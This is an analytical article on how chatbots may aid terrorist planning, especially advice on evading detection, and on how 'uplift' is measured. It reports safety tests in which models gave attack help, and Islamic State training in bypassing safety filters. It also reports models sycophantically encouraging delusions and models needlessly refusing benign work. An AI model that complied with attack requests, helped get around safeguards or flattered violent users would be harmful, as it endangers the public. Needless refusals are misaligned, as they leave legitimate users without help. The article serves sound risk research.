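# Chatbots and terrorist attack planning: advice on avoiding detection, and how much help a model adds

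## Chatbots, dual-use knowledge and what "uplift" means

A chatbot is a program that answers questions in ordinary language. The best-known ones run on general-purpose AI models, which have learned from very large amounts of text and can explain, translate, write code and plan across many subjects. At least 700 million people use the leading systems every week, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), the scientific assessment that grew out of the 2023 AI safety summit at Bletchley Park. The same broad knowledge that helps a chemistry student or a journalist could also help someone planning a terrorist attack.

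People disagree about how worrying that is. Their disagreement is about what a model could add to an attack, how researchers can measure this, and what the measurements and known cases show.

### How a chatbot differs from a search engine

A search engine returns a list of pages that other people wrote for other purposes. A householder with a broken boiler has to guess the right search terms, open several pages, notice that two contradict each other, decide which writer knows the subject, and work out whether advice about one make of boiler applies to hers. If she gets stuck halfway through the repair, she has to start again with new search terms.

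A chatbot does much of that work. She describes the boiler and the fault, and gets one answer that combines many sources and fits her case. If a part looks different from the description, she can say so and get a revised instruction. If she explains what she has already tried, the model may spot her mistake.

The same holds for somebody with a violent plan. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism* (2026), a brief from the think tank CSIS, acknowledges that much of the information that would help is already online. But AI can organise and personalise the material faster, and can advise on problems as they come up. Bengio and colleagues similarly argue that chatbots let novices find relevant information about biological and chemical weapons, and put it in context, faster than internet searches alone would. Models can also convey some tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people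 normally acquire by doing the work.

Asking a chatbot is also more private than asking a teacher, a shop assistant or an online forum, because there is no person on the other end who might wonder about the reason for the question. The company that runs the service may still keep records and check them.

Sceptics reply that a determined person could have found the information anyway. Adam Hadley, who directs Tech Against Terrorism, an organisation that tests AI models for terrorist misuse, takes up this objection in the Combating Terrorism Center's *Guardrails Under Test* (2026). He thinks it assumes that a single paragraph turns someone who cannot build a device into someone who can. He expects a chatbot to help in many small ways over a long exchange, such as correcting a misunderstanding, helping the person overcome a hesitation or giving them the sense that someone is taking the project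 seriously. This is plausible, but his own organisation graded only single answers to single questions in its first round of tests. The CSIS brief predicts only a modest rise in the competence of low-level attackers, because untrained attackers often fail through stress, inexperience or bad logistics, none of which a chatbot can remove.

### Dual-use knowledge

Dual-use knowledge has legitimate uses but can also serve an attack. Chemistry is the standard example. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) points out that a system that improves chemical synthesis may support both medicines and toxic substances. Similarly, a factory's safety officer needs to know which materials are dangerous to store near each other, and a saboteur might want the same information.

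Knowledge outside science can also be dual-use. A journalist protecting a source or a woman leaving a violent husband needs advice on limiting what phones and online accounts reveal, and so does a person hiding from the police. A concert organiser may ask where the audience will bunch up on the way out so that she can place stewards there, but an attacker would learn from the same answer where the crowd is densest.

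The same answer, word for word, could be right for one reader and dangerous for the other, depending on what each intends to do with it. The model usually has only the reader's word for that. A stated purpose is weak evidence because it is easy to invent, yet many models rely on it heavily, as later tests show.

Blanket refusal would be a poor solution. Bengio and colleagues give the example of a user who asks about weaknesses in national plans for responding to biological threats. The answer could inform a malicious actor, but people also need it for education and defence. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* warns that excessive secrecy can obstruct public-health preparedness and independent safety research, and argues for restricting only "exceptionally dangerous procedural information". That suggests a workable distinction between explaining why a class of material is hazardous, which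 is useful to a great many people, and giving a complete procedure for turning it into a weapon, which is useful to very few.

### Uplift and its baseline

Because so much information is already public, an alarming answer from a chatbot shows little by itself about how much it helped the person who received it. Uplift is the difference between what a person can achieve with access to a model and what they could achieve without it. The baseline is what the person is assumed to have without the model, which may be ordinary web search, an older model, or a freely downloadable one.

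Uplift therefore depends on the person as well as on the answer. An answer saves a few hours for somebody who would have found the same facts in a library that day, but it gives much more help to somebody who would otherwise have given up. An expert may gain only speed, and Bengio and colleagues describe a continuing debate over whether dangerous capabilities mainly make existing experts more efficient or mainly enable novices. A confident but wrong answer gives no uplift and could set its reader back.

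Definitions of uplift differ in what they compare. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) addresses chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. It defines uplift as the increase a model causes in a non-expert's ability to plan or carry out an attack, relative to public tools alone. It also distinguishes between help writing a new plan and help improving an existing one. Hadley compares information, defining uplift as the difference between what a person could assemble from ordinary public sources and what the model supplies.

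These two measures can give different results. A reader may be unable to act on a text that goes well beyond anything a search would return, yet get a great deal of help from a patient explanation of public facts. Encouragement, which Hadley considers important, adds no information but could change what a person does.

Organisations also use the word loosely, and *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) finds that several of their usages contradict one another. The research organisation RAND counts any increase in human performance from access to AI. The UK's AI Safety Institute (since renamed the AI Security Institute) ties the term to real-world harmful tasks by bad actors. OpenAI rarely uses it, and when it does, it means changes between versions of a model, with no human in the comparison. Two reports of "low uplift" may therefore refer to different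 things.

The choice of baseline can also change how much risk a single model appears to add. Suppose a company releases five models over two years, and each helps a novice slightly more than the last. Every release adds little compared with its predecessor, but the fifth may add a lot compared with web search. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) describes this as a "boiling frog" dynamic, in which shifting baselines let total risk rise undetected. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) accepts that comparison with other models can be informative, but calls it bad policy to justify each new downloadable release by comparison with the previous one. This matters in practice because, according to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), Google DeepMind's safety framework formally allows the company to justify deployment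 decisions by the marginal increase in risk relative to competitors.

*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) argues that releasing a new model adds minimal risk if the model only replicates what is already cheap and accessible elsewhere. Withholding such a model would do little to protect anyone. Comparing a new model with existing ones is the right way to judge what its release changes, but judging the total help now available to an attacker requires a fixed baseline, such as access to a search engine but no AI. The same framework criticizes most current evaluations for still not systematically comparing models with either existing tools or other models.

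### Capability, willingness and safeguards

Capability is what a model can do or explain when it does not refuse. Willingness is whether it agrees to a harmful request; some authors, including Hadley, call this "disposition". "Willingness" here describes how the model responds and does not imply that it has wishes.

Capability and willingness need separate tests because a model can fail on one and pass on the other. A small, weak model may agree to every request but produce nonsense that is of no use to an attacker. A strong model may have thorough knowledge of explosives chemistry and reliably decline to share it with somebody who wants to hurt people, but it is safe only as long as the refusals hold. Hadley treats capability as the upper limit of the threat and willingness as what decides how much of it reaches a user. He also thinks dangerous capability is unavoidable in a good model,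 since a system that can reason like a chemist with a doctorate will understand explosives too.

"A refusal rate is not a safety rating," as Tech Against Terrorism puts it, because the severity of the help matters more than how often the model declines. A model that refuses 95 of 100 requests but answers the other five expertly could be more dangerous than one that answers 50 badly.

Safeguards are the measures that developers and companies use to prevent harmful use, and they work at different points:

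- Before or during training, developers can remove hazardous material from the data, so that the model never learns it well. This lowers capability. It is hard to do cleanly, because whether a given document is harmful depends on context, and because the datasets are enormous.
- Refusal training lowers willingness. People rate the model's answers, and further training makes the preferred kind, including refusals of harmful requests, more likely.
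- Filters leave the model as it is. Separate software screens what the user types and what the model produces, and blocks what it recognises as dangerous.
- Account monitoring looks for signs of malicious use in people's conversations, and the company can then ban the user.

Companies increasingly combine several of these safeguards because one may catch what another misses. None is reliable alone. Bengio and colleagues report that attempts to get around safeguards succeed less often than they used to, but still at a relatively high rate. Even so, several companies relied on additional safeguards when they released models in 2025, because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons.

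### Hosted and open-weight models

The available safeguards depend on how people access the model. A model's weights are the numbers, set during training, that determine its answers. Anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run the model.

The company behind a hosted model keeps the weights on its own computers, and people use the model through a website, an app or a programming interface. The company can log and filter conversations, correct a flaw for everyone at once, and cut off a user. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the weights for anyone to download, run privately and alter. No one can recall the weights after that, and although websites that host them can delete their copies, this will stop only casual users, because a motivated one can find a copy elsewhere.

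Open weights have large benefits. Researchers can examine the model, a hospital or law firm can use it without sending confidential data to another company, and developers can adapt it to languages that commercial AI companies neglect. Hadley, whose article is mainly a warning about these models, says he is not arguing against publishing weights.

Whoever holds an open-weight model's file also controls its safeguards. No company can ban their account or read their logs, and they can undo the model's refusal training. The main limit on what the model can contribute is then its capability, so removing hazardous training data matters more for open-weight models than for hosted ones. Bengio and colleagues cite evidence that removing such data can be ten times more effective against harmful retraining than defences developers add afterwards, though it may impair some beneficial uses.

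CSIS counted 368,944 text-generation models on the sharing site Hugging Face in May 2026, but the count does not measure how many of them could help anyone do anything difficult. The strongest open-weight models are also too large to run on home equipment. Hadley regards this as a logistical problem that disappears once someone with the necessary hardware offers an altered version as an online service. The operator of such a service would have no interest in safeguards. In early 2026 Bengio and colleagues put the leading open-weight models less than a year behind the leading closed ones on prominent benchmarks, so refusals by the best hosted models may offer protection only for a limited time.

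### What CBRN covers

Discussions of AI misuse often focus on CBRN weapons. Chemical weapons injure or kill with toxic chemicals. Biological weapons use living organisms, such as bacteria and viruses, or the toxins they produce. Radiological weapons do harm through radiation or radioactive contamination, without a nuclear explosion. Nuclear weapons release the energy of fission or fusion. The abbreviation CBRNE adds explosives.

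The CBRN category is meant to capture severe attacks. Gupta and colleagues, for instance, considered only scenarios in which attackers aim to cause 100 or more casualties. The category describes ordinary terrorism poorly, since guns and several types of bomb accounted for over 80 percent of terrorist attacks in the last decade, according to CSIS. Even within CBRN, researchers have paid less attention to chemical risks than to biological ones.

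Hadley sees the same imbalance in government testing. A US government centre examines new models before release under agreements that cover cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. He objects that officials merely assume terrorist misuse falls within one of these areas. None of the three covers a request for help hiding a planned shooting from family and police.

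## Why advice on avoiding detection worries investigators

In the summer of 2025, the AI developers OpenAI and Anthropic ran safety tests on each other's models. According to The Guardian's *ChatGPT offered bomb recipes and hacking tips during safety tests* (2025), OpenAI's GPT-4.1 gave detailed help with an attack on a sports venue in one simulated conversation, including advice on covering tracks.

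### The 2025 exercise

*Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) describes Anthropic's half of the work. An "auditor", a version of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 without the usual refusal training, played the user. It started from about 250 written scenarios and held conversations with each model under test. Most ran to 32 turns and some to 80. A second copy of Claude scored the transcripts, usually without information on which model had produced them.

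The auditor tested the models under more permissive conditions than the public would meet. It used the interface for software developers, which lacks some of the instructions and filters that ChatGPT can add. Each company had also relaxed some of its remaining filters so that the tests could run. The auditor could also write the system prompt, which is the set of standing instructions a model receives before a conversation begins, and the worst results came when those instructions encouraged cooperation.

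Under these conditions the tested models cooperated with requests about buying nuclear materials, making improvised bombs and planning terrorist attacks on sporting events or dams. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were especially permissive. Bowman and colleagues report that a direct request was enough in most cases and that the auditor only occasionally had to retry or invent an excuse. The Guardian's article gives the impression that repeated attempts or an excuse were necessary.

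In the sports-venue conversation, the auditor gave a protective reason for asking, received only general categories of attack at first, and then pushed for specifics. According to the Guardian, the chatbot's answers then included weak points at named arenas, explosives formulas, sources of illegal guns, ways to overcome moral inhibitions, escape routes and safe houses. Escape routes and safe houses help an attacker get away afterwards, but the Guardian does not report whether the advice on covering tracks also dealt with staying unnoticed during weeks of preparation.

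Anthropic's team was "somewhat concerned" about misuse of every model in the exercise, including Anthropic's own, except OpenAI's o3, which works through a problem before answering. Claude Opus 4 showed many of the same behaviours as the GPT models, though it resisted more and often needed a more elaborate excuse before it complied. The team acknowledged that safeguards outside the models, which it did not test, might block much of this in practice. Its scores cannot serve as compliance rates, because the averages depend heavily on which scenarios the team chose.

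In its own account of the exercise, OpenAI (2025) cautioned against treating results from deliberately difficult tests as representative of real-world misbehaviour. It added that GPT-5, launched that August, resisted misuse substantially better. Anthropic could not check this during the exercise because GPT-5 was not yet available.

Ardi Janjeva of the UK's Centre for Emerging Technology and Security told The Guardian that the examples were "a concern", but he saw no "critical mass of high-profile real-world cases". He expected misusing the newest models to become harder, given enough resources and cooperation. The lack of cases is meaningful evidence because attacks are public and police examine attackers' devices afterwards, but it is weaker evidence about concealment than about weapons. A novel weapon would stand out, while a plotter who had received good advice on staying quiet might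 look like one whom nobody happened to report.

### How plots come to light

Most attacks take some preparation, which creates detection opportunities, or points at which police, a company or an acquaintance could notice the plot.

- **Contact with trainers and associates.** A would-be attacker who wants instruction has to find somebody willing to give it. That person may already be under investigation, may be an informer, or may simply talk.
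- **Purchases.** A shop assistant may wonder why a customer with no farm, workshop or laboratory wants a particular product.
- **Reconnaissance.** Security staff may notice a visitor who keeps coming back and shows more interest in the entrances than in the exhibition.
- **Online activity.** Moderators, researchers and undercover officers read extremist channels, and other members sometimes report what they see there.
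- **Remarks to others.** People announce grievances, make threats, hint at plans or say goodbye.

A large conspiracy creates more such opportunities than a plot by one or two people, because its members have to meet, exchange messages and trust one another. techUK's *MI5 Director General issues latest threat update* summarises an October 2025 speech by the head of MI5, the UK's domestic security service. He said that MI5 and the police had disrupted 19 late-stage attacks since the start of 2020, and that individuals and small groups had become the main focus of investigations.

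Even when terrorists act alone, other people often know about their beliefs or plans. Gill, Horgan and Deckert (2014), in *Bombing Alone*, studied 119 lone-actor terrorists in the United States and Europe. In 82 percent of cases, other people knew about the grievance behind the plot, and in 79 percent they knew about the offender's extremist beliefs. In 64 percent, the offender had told family or friends that he or she intended to take part in terrorism-related activity.

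Schuurman, Bakker and colleagues (2018) examined 55 cases in *Lone Actor Terrorist Attack Planning and Preparation* and similarly found that most of the attackers were poor at operational security (keeping plans from being discovered). They leaked their motives and capabilities in many ways, often months or even years before they acted. Most also kept up social ties that sustained their motivation or helped them prepare.

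These figures probably overstate how easy detection is. Researchers look back from a known attacker, so a remark that seemed like bluster at the time looks like a warning. Many people who say similar things never hurt anyone. An attacker's sister may also know about his plan but not believe it, or not want to call the police on him.

Still, investigators depend on people like her. In his October 2026 speech, MI5's director general, Ken McCallum, asked parents worried about what their teenagers find online to speak to a teacher, a health professional or somebody else they trust, as LBC's *'In this new world, we should expect to be tested'* (2026) reports. He also said an investigation into a radicalised 13-year-old in the UK had produced information that helped a foreign partner prevent a lethal attack.

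### What a private adviser could change

Weapons advice matters mainly to attackers who want a weapon they cannot already obtain or use. An attacker who plans to use a knife or a car does not need to know any chemistry, and the best defence against him is for somebody to notice in time. Advice on avoiding detection could help almost any plotter, whatever the weapon. It could also give a bomb-maker more time to fail and try again. Investigators therefore have reason to take it as seriously as technical instructions.

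A chatbot could remove signals in two main ways. It could replace some human contacts, and it could correct amateur mistakes.

Without a chatbot, a man who wants to attack a public building but does not know how to plan it might look for an experienced extremist online, join a closed group or ask a friend who has served in the army. Each approach reveals his intentions to somebody who could report him. If a chatbot answers his questions instead, none of these people learns what he intends.

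A chatbot could also take the place of a confidant. This concern is more speculative, but it matters because so many of the offenders whom Gill, Horgan and Deckert studied had confided in family or friends. A friend who hears about a violent plan may be horrified, argue against it or call the police. A chatbot might keep the plan quiet and even encourage it. Bowman and colleagues found that every model they tested sometimes validated the apparent delusions of simulated users. Typically the model first questioned the belief and suggested help, then became encouraging after the user ignored the suggestion. Those conversations were not about terrorism, but a chatbot could respond the same way to a lonely man with a violent grievance.

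The second route is to review a plan for the mistakes that usually expose beginners. In an organised group, an experienced associate would tell a recruit that he was talking too freely, or that an unnecessary purchase would attract attention. A person acting alone normally has nobody to do this, but a chatbot could provide at least some of that criticism.

How much a chatbot's advice on avoiding detection would help depends on why lone attackers are so careless. Some mistakes come from ignorance, and advice can correct those. But extremist groups have circulated security manuals for decades, and most of the attackers whom Schuurman and colleagues studied were still bad at secrecy. A man who posts threats because he is furious, or who tells a friend because he wants admiration, may already know that silence would be safer, and reading it in a chatbot's answer might not make him more disciplined.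 The advice seems likely to help patient, motivated people who lack experience the most, and impulsive people much less.

Physical preparation also leaves traces that a chatbot's advice can't remove. A plotter who buys something still deals with a seller, and his family may still notice that he has stopped going to work. Bad advice could even expose him, for instance by leading him to do something elaborate and odd when ordinary behaviour would have gone unnoticed.

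### An illustrative calculation

A simple sum shows how modest changes could add up. Its numbers are invented and do not estimate real detection rates.

Suppose that every plot passes through six detection opportunities, each with a 30% chance that somebody notices and acts. Suppose also that the opportunities are independent, so getting past one doesn't change a plotter's chance of getting past the next. The plot goes unnoticed only if all six fail, and the chance of that is 0.7⁶, or about 12%.

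If a chatbot's advice cuts each 30% chance to 20%, the share of plots that nobody notices becomes 0.8⁶, or about 26%. More than twice as many plots go unnoticed, even though the advice makes only a moderate difference at each point.

Replacing human contacts would remove some opportunities for detection. If two of the original six disappear and the other four each still have a 30% chance of exposing the plot, about 24% of plots go unnoticed. Losing two contacts therefore reduces detection nearly as much as being somewhat more careful at every stage.

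But the chat may create a seventh opportunity to catch the plot. A company that runs a hosted model can review conversations and sometimes refer a user to the police, a process that a later section examines. If the company has a 50% chance of catching the plot, the plotter's 26% chance of going undetected falls to 13%, almost what it was without the advice. To cancel the benefit of the advice, the company would have to catch about 55% of these plotters. If a plotter runs an open-weight model on his own computer, no company can review his conversations, so he would keep the full benefit of any useful advice.

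The least realistic assumption is that the chances of discovery at each point are independent. Somebody who is careless with purchases is probably careless with remarks and online posts too. Suppose that half of all plotters are careless, with a 50% chance of discovery at each of the six points, and half are careful, with a 10% chance. The average chance at each point is still 30%. But almost all the careless plotters are discovered, while 53% of the careful ones are not, so about 27% of all plots go unnoticed, compared with 12% under independence. If advice made every careless plotter careful, that share would rise to 53%.

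Real opportunities to detect a plot can also lead to others. A worried teacher's call may mean little by itself, but it can lead police to look at purchases and online accounts they would otherwise have ignored. Without that call, they might not make several later discoveries either. Police may also receive a warning and wrongly dismiss it, which the sum would count as a success. The exact percentages are therefore unreliable. An adviser can still reduce the chance that somebody stops a plot by making it harder to detect at several stages, without making it invisible at any of them.

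### What MI5 has reported

There is still little evidence from real investigations. McCallum addressed AI in his annual threat update on 13 October 2026, and LBC's *AI could give terrorists access to bioweapons if guardrails fail* quotes him: "We've caught terrorists seeking to exploit AI to improve their reconnaissance and attack methodologies." He added that drones using AI were a new development in this.

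This statement is important because it comes from the head of an agency that sees cases the public does not. But "seeking to exploit" leaves open whether the AI gave any useful help, and the sentence mentions reconnaissance and attack methods but not concealment. Reconnaissance and concealment have some overlap, since a person who can learn about a target from home may need fewer visits during which a guard could notice him, but McCallum did not draw that connection in the quoted remarks.

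He was also speaking about people MI5 had caught. Their cases show that some terrorists try to use AI, and that using it did not keep these people from being discovered. MI5 cannot tell from these cases how many others used AI and escaped notice. It would have the same problem with any method of concealment, because it learns most about the plotters who hide badly.

McCallum gave the most weight to a different danger, that AI could change what is possible with biological weapons. He said this had not yet happened. In answer to questions, he worried that "comparatively low sophistication actors" might gain capability if safeguards failed. He noted that many terrorists have wanted chemical, biological or radiological weapons for the last 25 years and have found them hard to get.

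He also announced an AI Threat Assessment Centre within MI5, which will work with the National Crime Agency and the National Cyber Security Centre. Its assessments are meant to "separate the bluster from the realities", according to Rediff's *AI Poses Grave National Security Risks, Says MI5 Head* (2026). If the centre publishes any findings, they could help settle whether plotters are getting useful advice on avoiding detection or mostly asking without getting useful answers.

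### Why the advice is hard to restrict

Most people who want to avoid being watched have good reasons, such as protecting a journalistic source or leaving a violent husband. A husband who can see that his wife has contacted a refuge may learn of her plans before she is safe.

A dissident under an authoritarian regime needs to talk to other dissidents without the police learning who they are. This case is especially difficult for people who write chatbot rules, because the dissident really is avoiding state investigators. A rule against helping people evade the police would expose peaceful campaigners in such a country, even though it would protect the public elsewhere.

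The distinction between explaining a hazard and supplying a full procedure works for weapons but not for advice on avoiding detection, because a woman leaving her husband needs complete, practical instructions. Telling her only that phones can reveal a person's location would be of little use.

Removing the subject from a model's training data would also be unattractive, because privacy advice overlaps with everyday computer security. Organisations that support journalists and abuse victims publish such advice openly. A chatbot can tailor it to one person's situation, which is as useful to a plotter as to an abuse victim.

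A model can still use context, refusing when a user connects concealment with violence, for example by asking how to hide a planned shooting from his family. This is worth doing, and a later section reports how often chatbots comply with such requests. It is much less effective against a user who never mentions the violence, because his questions may look exactly like those of someone in danger.

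In a second invented example, a million people ask a chatbot for privacy advice in a month, and ten of them are planning attacks. A very good filter refuses nine of the ten plotters and wrongly refuses only 1% of everybody else. It still turns away about 10,000 people with legitimate needs, or more than 1,000 for each plotter it refuses. The refused plotters can try another model or a public guide. Some of the other people refused may be frightened and conclude that no help is available.

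A developer can reduce harmful compliance without refusing a great many harmless requests, at least in the scenarios Bowman and colleagues chose. Of the models they tested, o3 had the most inappropriate refusals, scoring high on this measure in about 4% of transcripts. Claude Sonnet 4 appeared similarly cautious about misuse, yet scored high in fewer than 1%. The needless refusals clustered in benign work in fields such as cybersecurity, where innocent and malicious requests look alike. The same is true of requests for privacy advice, and the people making them often have stronger reasons not to explain themselves.

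A company that hosts a model can look at an account's whole history instead of a single answer. A question about location sharing reveals little by itself, but it is much more worrying if the same account has spent a week asking about crowds at one stadium and praising past attackers. Reading conversations for such patterns could catch plotters without denying ordinary users the advice. But the company would have to monitor people who came to it for help in escaping surveillance, and a dissident might reasonably fear what would happen if his government demanded the records.

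## How attackers have used chatbots so far

McCallum did not say how many terrorists MI5 had caught trying to exploit AI. Two organisations have counted the public cases, and their totals differ.

### Counting the cases

Thomas Renard, Joana Cook and Uljana Vlagyimirova of the International Centre for Counter-Terrorism (ICCT), a research institute in The Hague, found 12 violent plots in which the plotters used chatbots to prepare. The plots involved 15 people. Six were completed attacks, and 11 date from 2025 or later. Their report, *“Tell me how to make a bomb” Terrorist use of conversational AI* (2026), covers only Europe and North America and leaves out the many extremists who use AI only to make or spread propaganda.

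Tech Against Terrorism's incident tracker has a higher total: by July 2026 it listed more than 30 cases in which AI had served as an "operational assistant" in a real plot or attack, Hadley writes in his article for the Combating Terrorism Center. The cases involved at least 11 tools, and he links them to more than 70 deaths.

The smaller count is more recent, so new cases can't explain the gap. Geography explains some of it, because the tracker covers the whole world and includes a bombing in Delhi, which the ICCT's rules exclude. Judgments about motive may explain more of it, because researchers have to decide whether a school stabbing or a suicide in an exploding car is terrorism, and two careful teams could decide differently. The term "AI tools" may also cover more than chatbots.

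Both counts depend on somebody making the facts public. The Tech Against Terrorism announcement carried by Deutscher Präventionstag (2026), a German crime-prevention congress, explicitly refers to "public cases". Police and companies hold records that outsiders may never see, or may see too late. OpenAI, for example, had suspended the account of the Tumbler Ridge school attacker in Canada months before the shooting but did not tell the police. Even a public case may contain very little information. The ICCT paper opens with a teenager whom police arrested in Montreal in late August 2026 on suspicion of planning a school attack. Police allege that he used AI in the "potential planning" but have not disclosed what he asked or what he got back.

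The concentration of cases since 2025, which Broekaert and Webber (2025) also noted in *AI Use in Terrorist Plots and Attacks Surges in 2025*, may partly reflect the rapid growth of chatbot use in general. Suppose that 100 people plan attacks in each of two years, and that the share who use chatbots for any purpose rises from 10% to 50%. Investigators would find chatbot histories in 50 cases instead of 10, even if none of the plotters had learned anything useful.

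Brian Fishman, who works on strategic risks policy at OpenAI, made a similar point to the Southport Inquiry, a British public inquiry that followed the murder of three girls in 2024. Lawyers there showed him a list of more than 30 cases. According to Head Topics' *Southport Inquiry*, he answered that the number was not surprising because ChatGPT is by far the most widely used chatbot. He has an obvious interest in that explanation, but it is a fair reason not to treat the rise in cases as a measure of growing danger. It doesn't rule out that the chatbots helped, and the individual cases are more informative about that.

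### Five attacks

In three of the best-known cases, the attackers or plotters asked about explosives.

On 1 January 2025 Matthew Livelsberger, a 37-year-old soldier in the US Army's special forces, shot himself in a Tesla Cybertruck outside the Trump International Hotel in Las Vegas, and the vehicle exploded. He had used ChatGPT to seek guidance on explosives and tactics, according to tportal's *'Sretno i sigurno pucanje!'*, a Croatian summary of reporting by the Guardian. He died before he could be tried, but his use of the chatbot is well established because police recovered his questions. OpenAI said at the time that ChatGPT had given him information already public online, together with warnings. This is the company's own account, but it is plausible, and a special-forces soldier probably knew more about weapons than most people who might ask such questions.

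In May 2025 a man bombed a fertility clinic in Palm Springs, California, killing himself and injuring four other people. According to an FBI criminal complaint against an alleged accomplice, records from an AI chat application showed that the bomber had researched how to make powerful explosions. The FBI also alleged that the accomplice had sent him chemicals and stayed at his home, where the two experimented together. The alleged accomplice died in custody the following month, before any court could test these claims. If they are true, the bomber had a human collaborator who could supply materials and practical experience, so it would be hard to credit the chatbot with much of the result.

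The deadliest of the five cases was in Delhi, where a car bomb exploded near the Red Fort in November 2025, killing at least a dozen people and injuring more than 20. Tech Against Terrorism attributes the plot to a cell aligned with al-Qaeda whose "in-house engineer" had used ChatGPT and YouTube to research explosives and how to build devices. The National's *AI models provide assistance to terror attacks* (2026) reports that Tech Against Terrorism calls this an early and lethal example of AI as an operational assistant.

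The criminal charge, as CSIS describes it, is narrower. India's National Investigation Agency reportedly alleged in May 2026 that the main accused had used YouTube and ChatGPT to learn how to make a rocket, including the proportions of a mixture. The device that killed people was a car bomb, so the allegation leaves open whether anything he learned from ChatGPT went into it. He allegedly used YouTube too, which suggests that at least some of what he wanted was available without a chatbot, although a video can't answer questions about a mixture that has gone wrong.

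The other two cases involve planning more than building a weapon. In April 2025 a gunman killed two people at Florida State University, and prosecutors charged a student with murder. A year later Florida's attorney general opened a criminal investigation of OpenAI. He alleged that ChatGPT had advised the student on guns and ammunition, and on when and where the campus would be most crowded. OpenAI replied that the chatbot had given factual answers available from many public sources and had not encouraged violence.

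The attorney general's allegation is not a court finding, but he and the company could both be right. A student can see when a campus building is full, and a shop assistant would tell him which ammunition fits a gun. The chatbot may still have spared him some watching and some conversations that could have made somebody suspicious.

In May 2025 a 16-year-old boy stabbed three girls at a school in Pirkkala, Finland. He had allegedly used a chatbot to produce a manifesto and a plan, tportal reports. Head Topics also reports an allegation from the Southport Inquiry that OpenAI's chatbot gave him a map of the school after he researched school violence. A school map is easy to find, and a knife attack requires no technical instruction. The alleged help with the manifesto and plan matters more, because a search engine can't write them. That help may have turned a vague intention into a definite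 one, or it may have put what he had already decided to do into tidier words.

The public evidence does not establish that a chatbot gave the attacker a fact they could not easily have found elsewhere in any of these five cases. That weighs against the idea that a chatbot disclosed decisive technical information. It is weaker evidence against the gradual help and encouragement that Hadley worries about, because police and prosecutors tend to publish the few most incriminating questions from a chat history. It would be much harder to recognise from such extracts a long exchange in which a model cleared up small confusions or treated a violent project as reasonable.

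### What former Boko Haram members described

The most detailed evidence comes from research on Boko Haram, a jihadist insurgency based in north-east Nigeria. One of its two main factions is Islamic State West Africa Province (ISWAP). Antonia Juelich, a researcher at the Cambridge Programme on AI Science & Policy, held 57 interviews with 27 former members. She did the interviews face to face in north-east Nigeria, according to HSToday's *ISIS-Backed Terror Group Using Major AI Tools to Plan Attacks*, and published the results in July 2026.

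Juelich had worked on the group for almost a decade, but she says in MCAC's *How jihadist groups like Boko Haram use AI for acts of terror* (2026) that getting people to talk still took a lot of trust-building. That trust probably got her franker answers than a stranger would have received. Her interviewees are not a random sample, because they had left the group and were willing to talk to her. Fighters who stayed might describe things differently.

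Accounts of the study differ on when the interviews took place. Small Wars Journal's *Is AI Moving From Propaganda to Operations in Terrorist Organizations?* (2026) dates them to 2023 and 2024, with some in 2025, while Washington Examiner's *How Boko Haram adopted artificial intelligence* (2026) gives 2025 and 2026. The dates matter because models and their safeguards changed a great deal over those years. Interviewees named DeepSeek, which reached a wide audience only in January 2025, so at least some of what they described must be fairly recent.

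The former members said that both factions used chatbots before, during and after operations. They named ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok, Meta AI and DeepSeek, according to The Decoder's *Terrorist groups are using every major AI chatbot for attack planning*. Fighters asked for advice on planning raids, maintaining weapons, making explosive devices more powerful and keeping their activities secret. Vision of Humanity's *Terror groups are using Frontier AI to improve their tactical planning* adds that they asked how to use newly captured weapons and improve explosives carried by drones. Commanders also used AI to review completed missions. One former ISWAP member said they learned from these reviews to send smaller, better-coordinated units into battle instead of large numbers of fighters.

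One interviewee told Juelich that users could type or speak their questions. "It is like a human robot! We used it a lot," he said, according to ADF Magazine. The spoken option may be important in a group where some fighters read poorly or don't know the language of a weapon's manual. For them, a fair test of how much a chatbot helps would compare it with what a comrade knows, rather than with everything a fluent reader could find on the web.

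Both factions had also set up dedicated AI units, and liaisons from the Islamic State had trained their commanders, including in how to get around safety filters. The Islamic State has reportedly offered such training since 2023. In one session, the organisers demonstrated the tools to senior people on a large projector screen. The factions evidently expected a benefit, since they spent their commanders' time on the training, but it is harder to tell whether they got one.

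In one story from the interviews, ISWAP wanted its fighters to clear trenches on motorcycles and used AI to copy a jumping technique from a film. Eighteen fighters died in training and eight made the jump. If the account is accurate, the group adopted the advice enthusiastically but lost more fighters than it trained.

It is also unclear whether AI caused the change in raiding tactics. A commander who has lost many men in mass assaults has good reason to try smaller units whatever a chatbot recommends, and the Islamic State's liaisons could have given the same advice in person. The former member who credits AI may be right, but we can't tell from his testimony how much AI contributed and how much came from ordinary experience of war.

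Retrospective testimony has other weaknesses. People forget dates, merge separate events and repeat what they heard from others. A former fighter might exaggerate the group's sophistication to make his story more valuable, or play down his own part by crediting a chatbot. Twenty-seven people is also a small sample of the movement. But Juelich interviewed them twice each on average, which made it possible to return to a point and check it. They also came from both rival factions, and their agreement makes it unlikely that widespread use is an invention, even if some of the stories are exaggerated.

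The companies could check part of this against their own logs. The Decoder's article on the study includes no reply from any of them. It reports Juelich's finding that safety filters did not reliably prevent misuse. The ICCT publication goes further, saying her work shows how easily terrorist groups can bypass "all guardrails". The Decoder's version is better supported, because fighters who remember successes may well have forgotten the refusals, and interviews can't show how often the chatbots refused.

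Some former Boko Haram members said the group had previously considered mass-casualty weapons. Juelich sees this as a warning about future chemical and biological attacks, but describes the group's actual use of AI as conventional.

### Does AI change terrorism or make it more efficient?

In a journal article published in May 2026, two months before Juelich's study, three researchers at Coventry University argued that generative AI makes some of terrorists' work faster and cheaper. They saw little evidence so far that it gives terrorists new abilities.

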